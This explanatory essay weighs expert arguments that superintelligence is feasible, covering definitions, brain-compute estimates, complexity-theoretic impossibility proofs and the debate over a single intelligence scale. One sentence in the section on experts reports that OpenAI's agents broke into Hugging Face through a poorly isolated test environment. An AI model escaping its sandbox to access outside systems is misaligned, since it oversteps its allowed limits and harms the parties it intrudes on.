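# Expert arguments that superintelligence is feasible, and how to judge them

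## What superintelligence means and what is being claimed about it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system, or group of systems working together, that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The idea is about as old as the computer, but for most of its history it was discussed mainly by a few mathematicians, philosophers and science fiction writers. Several large companies now name it as their goal. In November 2026, the head of AI at Meta wrote that it was arriving, and Elon Musk wrote that it had arrived. Some researchers think it is decades away. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "superintelligence" for several things, and because "superintelligence is feasible" can mean at least four different claims.

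### The definitions and where they differ

Most later definitions go back to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a perceptive guess for 1965. He was less accurate about the date, as he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

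The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did more than anyone to popularize the word "superintelligence", has defined it twice. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it more loosely, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Fitch used this second definition as the starting point for an interview with Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia*.

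The third widely used definition comes from a petition, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. Its signatories include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Only the paragraph of context above the demand defines superintelligence, by describing AI companies' stated goal of building systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

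These definitions are alike for many purposes, but they differ on whom the machine has to outperform. For Good, it is any one person, however clever. Bostrom's 1998 definition uses the best human brains in each field as the standard, but his 2014 definition refers only to "humans", so a system well above the average lawyer, doctor and programmer but below the best of each would arguably qualify. "All humans" in the petition could mean each person individually or everyone combined. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute behind the petition, said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people combined would certainly count. His example doesn't settle whether a less capable system would count too.

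Researchers at Google DeepMind use yet another yardstick. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve the term for a system more capable than large organizations of humans. That is a much higher bar than Good's. An aircraft manufacturer designs things that none of its engineers could design alone, so a machine could surpass every one of those engineers and still lose to the firm. Bostrom had considered organizations too, and ruled that companies and the scientific community are not themselves superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, as he pointed out.)

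The definitions also differ in breadth. "Virtually all" and "essentially all" allow exceptions without naming them, and it is unclear whether driving a car or folding laundry counts as a "cognitive task". Mark Zuckerberg's definition, quoted in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, allows no exceptions, since it requires AI to surpass human intelligence "in every way". The definitions use "far", "greatly" and "significantly" for the margin over humans, but none gives a number. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

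Some companies add a purpose to the definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence", which is meant to far exceed human performance while remaining "in service of people", and suggests that choosing between such labels has become part of product planning. The purpose can be left out when judging feasibility, because whether a system can be built does not depend on whom it is meant to serve.

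### AGI, the intelligence explosion and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level below superintelligence and means an AI system that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) defines AGI more strictly, as a system that can do any cognitive task a human can, and criticises writers for often using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. The terms are easy to confuse. For example, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, they include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. No human can do all ten, so an AI that could would be close to what Bostrom meant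 by a superintelligence.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the whole notion of a human level. It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities shaped by evolution, and that nobody should expect machines to have the same profile. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new skills. The objection seems right about AGI, since "roughly human" means little for a system that is far better than people at one thing and worse than a child at another. It applies less to superintelligence, because exceeding the best humans at virtually everything is a clear enough condition even for an uneven system, provided that somebody can specify the tasks. The unevenness does suggest that AI may never be roughly human at everything at once, because by the time a system's weakest abilities reach the human level,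 its strongest may be far beyond it.

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, and an intelligence explosion is a process that might lead from the first to the second. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. It becomes an intelligence explosion when it speeds up at each round and no longer depends on human researchers. The term "intelligence explosion" comes from Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Some writers use the term more broadly. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, at any pace. Human engineers might also reach superintelligence slowly, without an explosion, and a self-improving system might stall before reaching it.

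"Singularity" is the loosest of these words. In mathematics it is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues explain why this is stronger than exponential growth. If a quantity $x$ grows in proportion to itself, $dx/dt = kx$, it grows exponentially and is finite at every date. If the rate of growth also rises with $x$, as in $dx/dt = kx^2$, the solution is $x(t) = x_0/(1 - kx_0t)$, which becomes infinite at the finite time $t = 1/(kx_0)$. Nobody expects a real system to get there, because friction and physical limits normally bend the curve into an S shape long before. In ordinary use the word has come to mean any very fast take-off, or a time when people can no longer predict or control technology. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, adds the futurist Ray Kurzweil's meaning, the merging of humans with machines, and complains that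 the executives who announce a singularity do not define it. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are "in the singularity", but there was no agreed condition for checking his claim.

### Four claims

The weakest claim is that superintelligence is possible. Alan Turing made it in 1951: "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). This claim is conditional and tentative, and it gives no method or date. Supporting it requires reasons to think that no law of nature or theorem rules superintelligence out, so the performance of current models has little bearing on it.

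A further claim is that today's kind of model will reach superintelligence with more computing power, more data and better engineering. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, made this claim in November 2026. In a post reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he wrote that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", rather than intelligence, now keep models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field. The claim fails if models lack some necessary ability that nobody knows how to supply. Bostrom suggested one possible missing ability, continual learning, in an interview quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* He said that current systems do not go on accumulating skill from experience as a person does in a job, and compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Genewein and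 colleagues do not commit to the claim. They list scaling up as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside large collectives of AI agents and recursive improvement, but they also include a change of paradigm.

Some experts also forecast when superintelligence could arrive. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that it could emerge within one to ten years. In the same article, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to comprehensively match even human-level skills. Supporting a forecast of this kind requires evidence about how fast AI abilities are rising, how far they still have to go, and whether the money and chips will keep coming.

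Musk made the strongest claim when he posted on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he did not say which model he meant and gave no specific evidence in the post. Confirming his claim would require measuring an existing system against the best people across something like the full range of cognitive work.

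An argument for one claim on this list does little to support the higher ones. If superintelligence has arrived, then it is possible, and somebody knows a method. But known methods might lead to it and still not do so by 2035, because the last stretch costs more than anyone will pay. A forecast might also come true through a method that nobody has thought of yet. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would refute all four claims, but even an excellent argument that it is possible gives almost no support to a particular date.

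The events around Musk's post are an example of this slide. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians were still examining the proof when Raj wrote about it. If the proof holds, an AI system working with a professional mathematician has done what nobody had managed since 1859, which is strong evidence that existing methods can carry at least part of mathematics beyond the best unaided humans. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a post in which Musk called the result "yet another mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence". A day later he declared superintelligence present without qualification. One theorem is not enough to support that claim, because the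 definitions cover virtually all tasks and a proof is not evidence that a system can draft a contract or run a hospital ward.

Wang reasons more carefully from the same proof. He holds that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever set themselves and that AI research is much less demanding, so what remains is practical detail. He assumes, without saying so, that tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, and that a system that can manage the hardest has the intelligence for all the others. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject this assumption in remarks quoted by The Week, saying that there is no single ladder that humans and machines are both climbing. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, made the same point to Musk, writing that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, yet no car drives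 itself in all conditions. Musk could answer that driving is not a cognitive task in the relevant sense, and the definitions would not settle the question. The gaps Wang himself lists also matter, because Bostrom's 2014 definition and the petition's are about performance, and a system without the know-how for a job does not outperform the people who have it. On Wang's account, then, superintelligence is not here yet, which is consistent with his description of it as "arriving".

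Sceptical statements are misapplied in the same way, sometimes by journalists. CBS News introduces the view that superintelligence "remains many years in the future" and then quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, saying that today's AI systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Her statement is about the present, so it contradicts Musk but not a forecast of ten years, and it does not affect Turing's sentence.

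### Who counts as an expert

Five kinds of people get called experts on this question, and they have seen different things.

Executives of the companies that train the most capable models are the best sources on those companies' budgets, chip orders and results from unreleased models. But the same post can also include claims on which they have no special knowledge. According to ETV Bharat, Wang wrote that, to many physicists, working out the atomic bomb would look like homework next to the Riemann hypothesis, and his position at Meta gives him no special knowledge of that comparison.

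Researchers inside these companies know how training runs behave and where models fail. Alpöge knows which steps of the proof came from him and which came from Claude, which a reader can't tell from the finished text. But people at one company rarely know what happens inside another, and most of them work on only a small part of the problem.

University researchers usually get access to a model only after its release and without its internal records, but they do know their own subjects. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge who works on network isolation, told Live Science that OpenAI's agents were able to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 because their test environment was poorly isolated. In the same interview he called AGI "still a long, long way off". That may be true, but a career in networking is not much preparation for forecasting AGI.

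Forecasters don't need to have built AI systems. Good ones know from experience how to turn trends and past cases into probabilities, and others can score their record. Philosophers such as Bostrom are skilled at working out what follows from a set of premises. That skill is most useful for judging whether superintelligence is possible, and it helps very little in judging whether next year's model will achieve it. Wilks suspected that science fiction lay behind the revival of the idea in Bostrom's book. Even if he was right about where the idea came from, the arguments for it still have to be answered separately.

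Many people belong to more than one group. Kokotajlo is a forecaster who used to work in a lab, and Genewein and his co-authors write partly as theorists but work at Google DeepMind. A speaker's group is therefore a poor guide to how much weight a statement deserves, and it is safer to judge evidence by how much it depends on trusting whoever presents it. An argument from the physics of computation is equally good from Musk and from LeCun, because a reader can check each step. Anyone can recompute a published trend, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. A company's report of its own test scores requires some trust, an expert's opinion in a survey requires more, and a chief executive's remark on a podcast may rest on trust alone. Taking the evidence in that order shows how much of the case holds without relying on anyone's honesty or motives.

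## Arguments from physics, computation and the human brain

The argument that depends least on anyone's honesty starts from the human brain. Brains are physical systems that produce general intelligence. If one physical system can do something, then in principle people can copy it or build another that does the same job. Nothing suggests that evolution gave humans the highest intelligence that physics allows. Someone who accepts all three premises should accept that superintelligence is possible. But each premise has critics, and showing that people could build superintelligence, not just that it is possible, requires more argument than it seems to.

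### The existence argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers bases what he calls the emulation argument on the first two premises. He uses "emulate" to mean simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its owner's behavior. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it "before long" (he allows centuries), and that the result will be a human-level AI. He calls a complex system a machine if its parts follow laws and interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart appear to do. He supports the second of these claims by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. The third is close to a definition, because he measures intelligence by what a system does.

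A Cartesian dualist would reject the first premise and hold that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways that no machine could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong version, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. John Searle and Ned Block object instead that an emulation could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. They may be right, but it doesn't matter here, because the definitions of superintelligence concern what a system can do, such as design a working vaccine, and not whether it understands anything.

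The second premise looks safe in principle, but much less safe as a practical plan. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, compared with around 100 billion in a human brain, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts.

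Chalmers also offers an evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He acknowledges that intelligence may have needed a long run of accidents, or a history too complex to repeat, but still thinks there is a prima facie case. Another difficulty is that anyone who wonders how hard intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, even if evolution failed on a trillion others. Our existence therefore shows that blind search can find intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that the search is easy, and philosophers still dispute how much weaker.

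The research group AI Impacts (2022) set out a ten-step version of the argument. No single person can match everyone else at every task, so a single brain doesn't prove that a machine could. Each brain might have room for only one career's worth of knowledge, in which case a machine that could do every job might have to be far larger and more expensive than a brain. AI Impacts therefore treats the whole human population as the existence proof, and counts the cost of a task as the labour of the one person who does it.

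It also separates what is physically possible from what people could bring about. The exact pattern of water that went over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes is possible, because it just happened, but perhaps nobody will ever be able to recreate it. Nobody can list where all the water was, and tiny errors would soon send the copy off course. AI Impacts thinks these problems don't arise for intelligence, though it gives little argument for this. The best reason is probably that an AI only has to do the work, not match any particular brain in detail, and presumably a great many arrangements of matter could do that.

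A note to the same argument raises the possibility that intelligent programs might be easy to recognise but infeasible to find, like the inputs to a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns any input into a short scrambled output. Given an output, people may know that a matching input exists, and they could check a candidate instantly, but they have no feasible way to find one. Evolution's success is some evidence that intelligent programs are not this hard to find.

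Even if all this is right, it doesn't show that superintelligence is feasible. AI Impacts defines "superhuman AI" as systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some, which is a lower bar than greatly exceeding the best people at virtually all of them. Chalmers likewise points out that a better emulation is just a more faithful copy, so emulation alone doesn't clearly lead beyond the human level. His case for going further relies on methods that engineers can keep improving, such as machine learning.

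That is why the third premise matters. Chalmers allows that humans may be as intelligent as anything can be, or may sit on a local peak with no easy way up, but he finds this implausible. It would also be an odd coincidence. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy and on the size of a baby's head, and AI Impacts notes that neither limit applies to machines. People do reach the ceiling on some tasks. Even a superintelligence could not beat a careful adult at tic-tac-toe, and it would not be much better at choosing lunch from a menu. But Go left room to surpass human players, and science and engineering seem to leave such room too.

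The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that the world itself limits how far computing power can improve predictions, because errors grow until extra power no longer helps. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts this limit but answers that humans may be far from it.

### Brains and chips compared

The idea that there is room above the brain becomes more concrete with numbers. AI Impacts quotes a comparison that Carlsmith drew from Bostrom's 2014 book:

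| | Human brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | Neurons fire at most hundreds of times | About 2 billion clock cycles | About 10 million |
| Signal speed | Some hundreds of metres per second | 300 million metres per second, using light | About 1 million |
| Size | Must fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse | No fixed limit |
| Copying | No known method | Copy the files | Not comparable |

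The first ratio suggests that a machine could get through a long chain of reasoning, in which each step has to wait for the one before, much faster than a person could. It doesn't mean that a chip thinks ten million times faster, because a clock tick and the firing of a neuron are different amounts of work. One neuron passes its signal on to thousands of others, and billions of neurons operate at the same time, which makes up for the brain's slow steps.

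Machines can also use far more power than a brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and current computers are not obviously more efficient per unit of useful thought. But a machine a thousand times less efficient than a brain would still need only 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Copying may be the most important advantage. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade and produces one surgeon, while a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has chips for.

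### How much computing power would match a brain

None of these ratios gives the total computation that a brain's work requires. Carlsmith tried to estimate it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. He looked for an amount sufficient for any cognitive task a brain can do, though not necessarily the smallest such amount. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build one, but a better design might need far fewer.

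He gives most weight to a method that adds up the signalling between neurons. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, starts from $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and assumes that a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. This gives

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 = 10^{13} \quad \text{to} \quad 10^{15} \times 1 = 10^{15}$$

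signals through synapses every second. A simple model needs about one operation to work out the effect of each signal on the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the simple model leaves something out, and arrives at $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Spread over $10^{11}$ neurons, that is between 100 and a million operations per second for each one. The upper figure would pay for a model of the neuron's electrical behaviour more detailed than he expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary. He also has to assume that learning fits within the same budget, and that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, don't add much to it.

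His other methods serve mainly as checks. One estimates the computation needed to roughly imitate a piece of the nervous system and scales it up to the whole brain. Scaling up from the retina gives anything from $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, depending on how much one thinks the retina does. Another method uses Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) summarises as a minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. If each operation corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

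Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed at under 10%. Those figures differ by a factor of a million, which reflects how little anyone knows about the brain. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. Still, 2020 hardware was already in the range. A V100, a common AI chip at the time, performed up to about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, so ten of them would reach his central figure for about $100,000. The Fugaku supercomputer, which performed $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s and cost about a billion dollars, was above the whole range from his preferred method, though reaching $10^{21}$ would take about 2,500 Fugakus.

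### The missing algorithm

Many people could afford ten V100s in 2020, but nobody had a human-level AI. Carlsmith's estimate applies only if we have the right software, which he repeatedly says may be very hard to create. Chalmers made the same point a decade earlier, writing that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Studying the brain may not reveal its algorithm, even with much better instruments. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, the 6502. They could observe and alter every part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

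Machine learning avoids this problem, because training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. But training takes far more computing power than running the result. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that uses about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture and took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times more. So a computer powerful enough to run a brain-like program might be far too weak to find one by training. How much more power it would need depends on how hard the program is to learn, and one group of researchers claims to have proved that it is too hard.

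### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

The proof appears in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by six cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour, and they give her every advantage they can think of. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so the algorithm she wants exists. Her data are free of errors and bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

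They also set her a very easy target. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of situations and human responses, and let $n$ be the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. Write $g$ for the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be one that a human might show, and $p$ for the probability that the program's response would be. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

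$$p \ge g + \epsilon(n).$$

So the program only has to beat guessing by a margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success meets the same condition.

Their theorem is that this problem is intractable, or more precisely NP-hard. On an assumption nearly all computer scientists share, this means that the time any method needs to solve it in general explodes as $n$ grows. The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a stream of examples, each labelled yes or no, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in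 2022 that it is intractable.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the examples from the puzzle, test the program it produced on fresh examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, they would conclude that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so the fast learning method can't exist. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which impresses people in casual use but differs from humans in exponentially many situations.

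In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof fails because $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning halfway through. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the contradiction step the learning method has to work on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on those examples. If the definition requires a method to work on all such distributions, the theorem is correct, but it is about learning arbitrary patterns. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed patterns can't be learned efficiently from examples.

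Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step works as before, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also show that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable. The networks succeeded because photographs are highly structured and the networks' designers chose an architecture suited to that structure, which researchers call an inductive bias. Human behaviour is highly structured too; a person's chess moves, for example, nearly always follow the rules of chess.

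One could defend the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose output nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps might make such an algorithm easy to learn, and that computer code for it probably already exists. If the steps are secret, as with a cipher whose key nobody shares, neither a machine nor another person could predict the result.

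Guerzhoy seems right on the central point, that this proof doesn't show that human-like AI is unlearnable. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable. Children give some reason to think it is, since they pick up human behaviour from limited and messy examples. They start with biases that evolution supplied, and an engineer would have to find a substitute, but the theorem gives no reason to think this is impossible.

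Even if the proof were sound, it would concern only the imitation of humans, and a superintelligence doesn't have to resemble us. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, trained on about five million games against itself and no human games. Van Rooij and her co-authors also accept that human-like AI is possible in principle, though they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are too. A sound version of their theorem would count against early dates for superintelligence and against the claim that known methods lead to it, but it wouldn't refute the existence argument.

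### The objection from Gödel's theorem

An older objection is to the existence argument itself. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. In a passage reproduced in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that every machine is such a system, so for any machine there is a statement it can't prove "but which we can see to be true". He concluded that minds are not machines. The usual reply is that we can see the statement to be true only if we know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human mind. Chalmers replies that even if Lucas is right, a superintelligent machine need not be a conventional computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, who defends an argument similar to Lucas's, believes that the brain relies on quantum processes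 that no algorithm can reproduce. But he still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build something that uses the same processes. If Penrose is right, though, more computing power of today's kind will not be enough, and the claim that known methods lead to superintelligence is false.

### How far these arguments reach

Together, these arguments make a strong case that superintelligence is possible. Anyone who denies it must hold either that something nonphysical does part of the brain's work or that human ability happens to lie near the limit of what any system can achieve, and there is little evidence for either. The arguments give much weaker support to the claim that known methods lead to superintelligence. Carlsmith's estimate suggests that computing power is probably not the obstacle to matching a brain, but it doesn't show that today's training methods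 will find the right program. Evidence about neurons and synapses can't confirm Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived.

The arguments don't establish a date either. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Those were personal judgments, and someone could accept every premise of his arguments and expect human-level AI in 2030 or in 2400.

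Commercial interest could influence the numbers that people put into an argument, though not whether the argument is valid. Carlsmith's project grew partly out of arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, and Carlsmith consulted the physicist Jared Kaplan about Landauer's principle. Amodei and Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic and now have a large stake in people believing that the hardware is sufficient. A reader who distrusts the estimate for that reason can redo it. If neurons fire ten times as often as Carlsmith assumed, the estimate rises tenfold, to between $10^{14}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP/s.

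## How far ability can rise above the human level

Superintelligence may be possible but not very useful, if there is little to gain from being cleverer than the cleverest people. The gain depends on the task and on what "cleverer" means. Some critics think the word is meaningless when comparing a machine with a person, because intelligence isn't one thing that a mind can have more or less of.

### Three forms of superintelligence

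In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization across many general fields. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

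Speed is the easiest of these to reason about. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than a person's would get through a 2,000-hour working year in 12 minutes. That would be a huge advantage in mathematics, which is nearly all thinking, and a smaller one in work that has to wait for physical processes. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, and points out that nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell. If a drug project spends half its time waiting for cells to grow, even infinitely fast thinking can only halve its length. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, but that advantage would come from the quality of its thinking rather than its speed.

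Running many copies of a model helps most when the work splits into parts. Ten thousand copies could each check one page of a tax code, but they might all get stuck on a proof that depends on a single idea, because copies of the same model probably have the same blind spots.

Quality is hard to describe because people can't easily picture an ability that no human has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to illustrate it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He says that someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody knew yet. But people in 1517 had the same brains as we do, so this is an example of accumulated knowledge. His comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a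 better illustration, since a million chimpanzees with a million years to think would presumably not invent the air conditioner.

### A formula for intelligence

IQ is no use for measuring how far a machine is above us, because an IQ score only gives a person's position relative to other people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed an absolute measure instead. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a formula:

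$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment $\mu$, such as a game of chess or a playground slide, receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's intelligence $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is therefore its average success over all these environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts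 about a thousandth as much.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it does extremely well in one environment and badly nearly everywhere else. A crude program that only remembers which actions have brought reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest score. It considers every environment in $E$, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

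The score can't be computed because $K$ can't be. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for identifying them. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments, and Legg and Veness worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

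A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, if the language is unrestricted, the choice of language can largely determine an agent's score. They describe a language that gives most of the weight to a world where any departure from one fixed routine brings zero reward forever. An agent that follows the routine then scores close to the maximum, however stupid the routine is, and AIXI can score close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

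Even with a sensible language, the weights are odd. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this principle.

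Still, the formula defines general ability without mentioning humans, and nothing in it puts humans near the top. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Also, if agent A does at least as well as agent B in every environment, and better in some, then A scores higher whichever language is used to set the weights.

### The objection that there is no single scale

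Kelly would say that this formula measures something that doesn't exist. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. Nobody can, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

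The Sydney professors Riemer and Peter deny that humans and machines are moving up a single scale of ability, and they offer a reason why people think they are. In remarks quoted by The Week, they say that AI is far better than us at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, but we imagine a mind catching up with ours because AI talks like us.

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, goes further in his essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017). He argues that general intelligence doesn't exist and that all intelligence is specialized for some situation. For example, he says a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. In his own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he adds that most human intelligence is in our civilization, not our brains. He also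 appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems.

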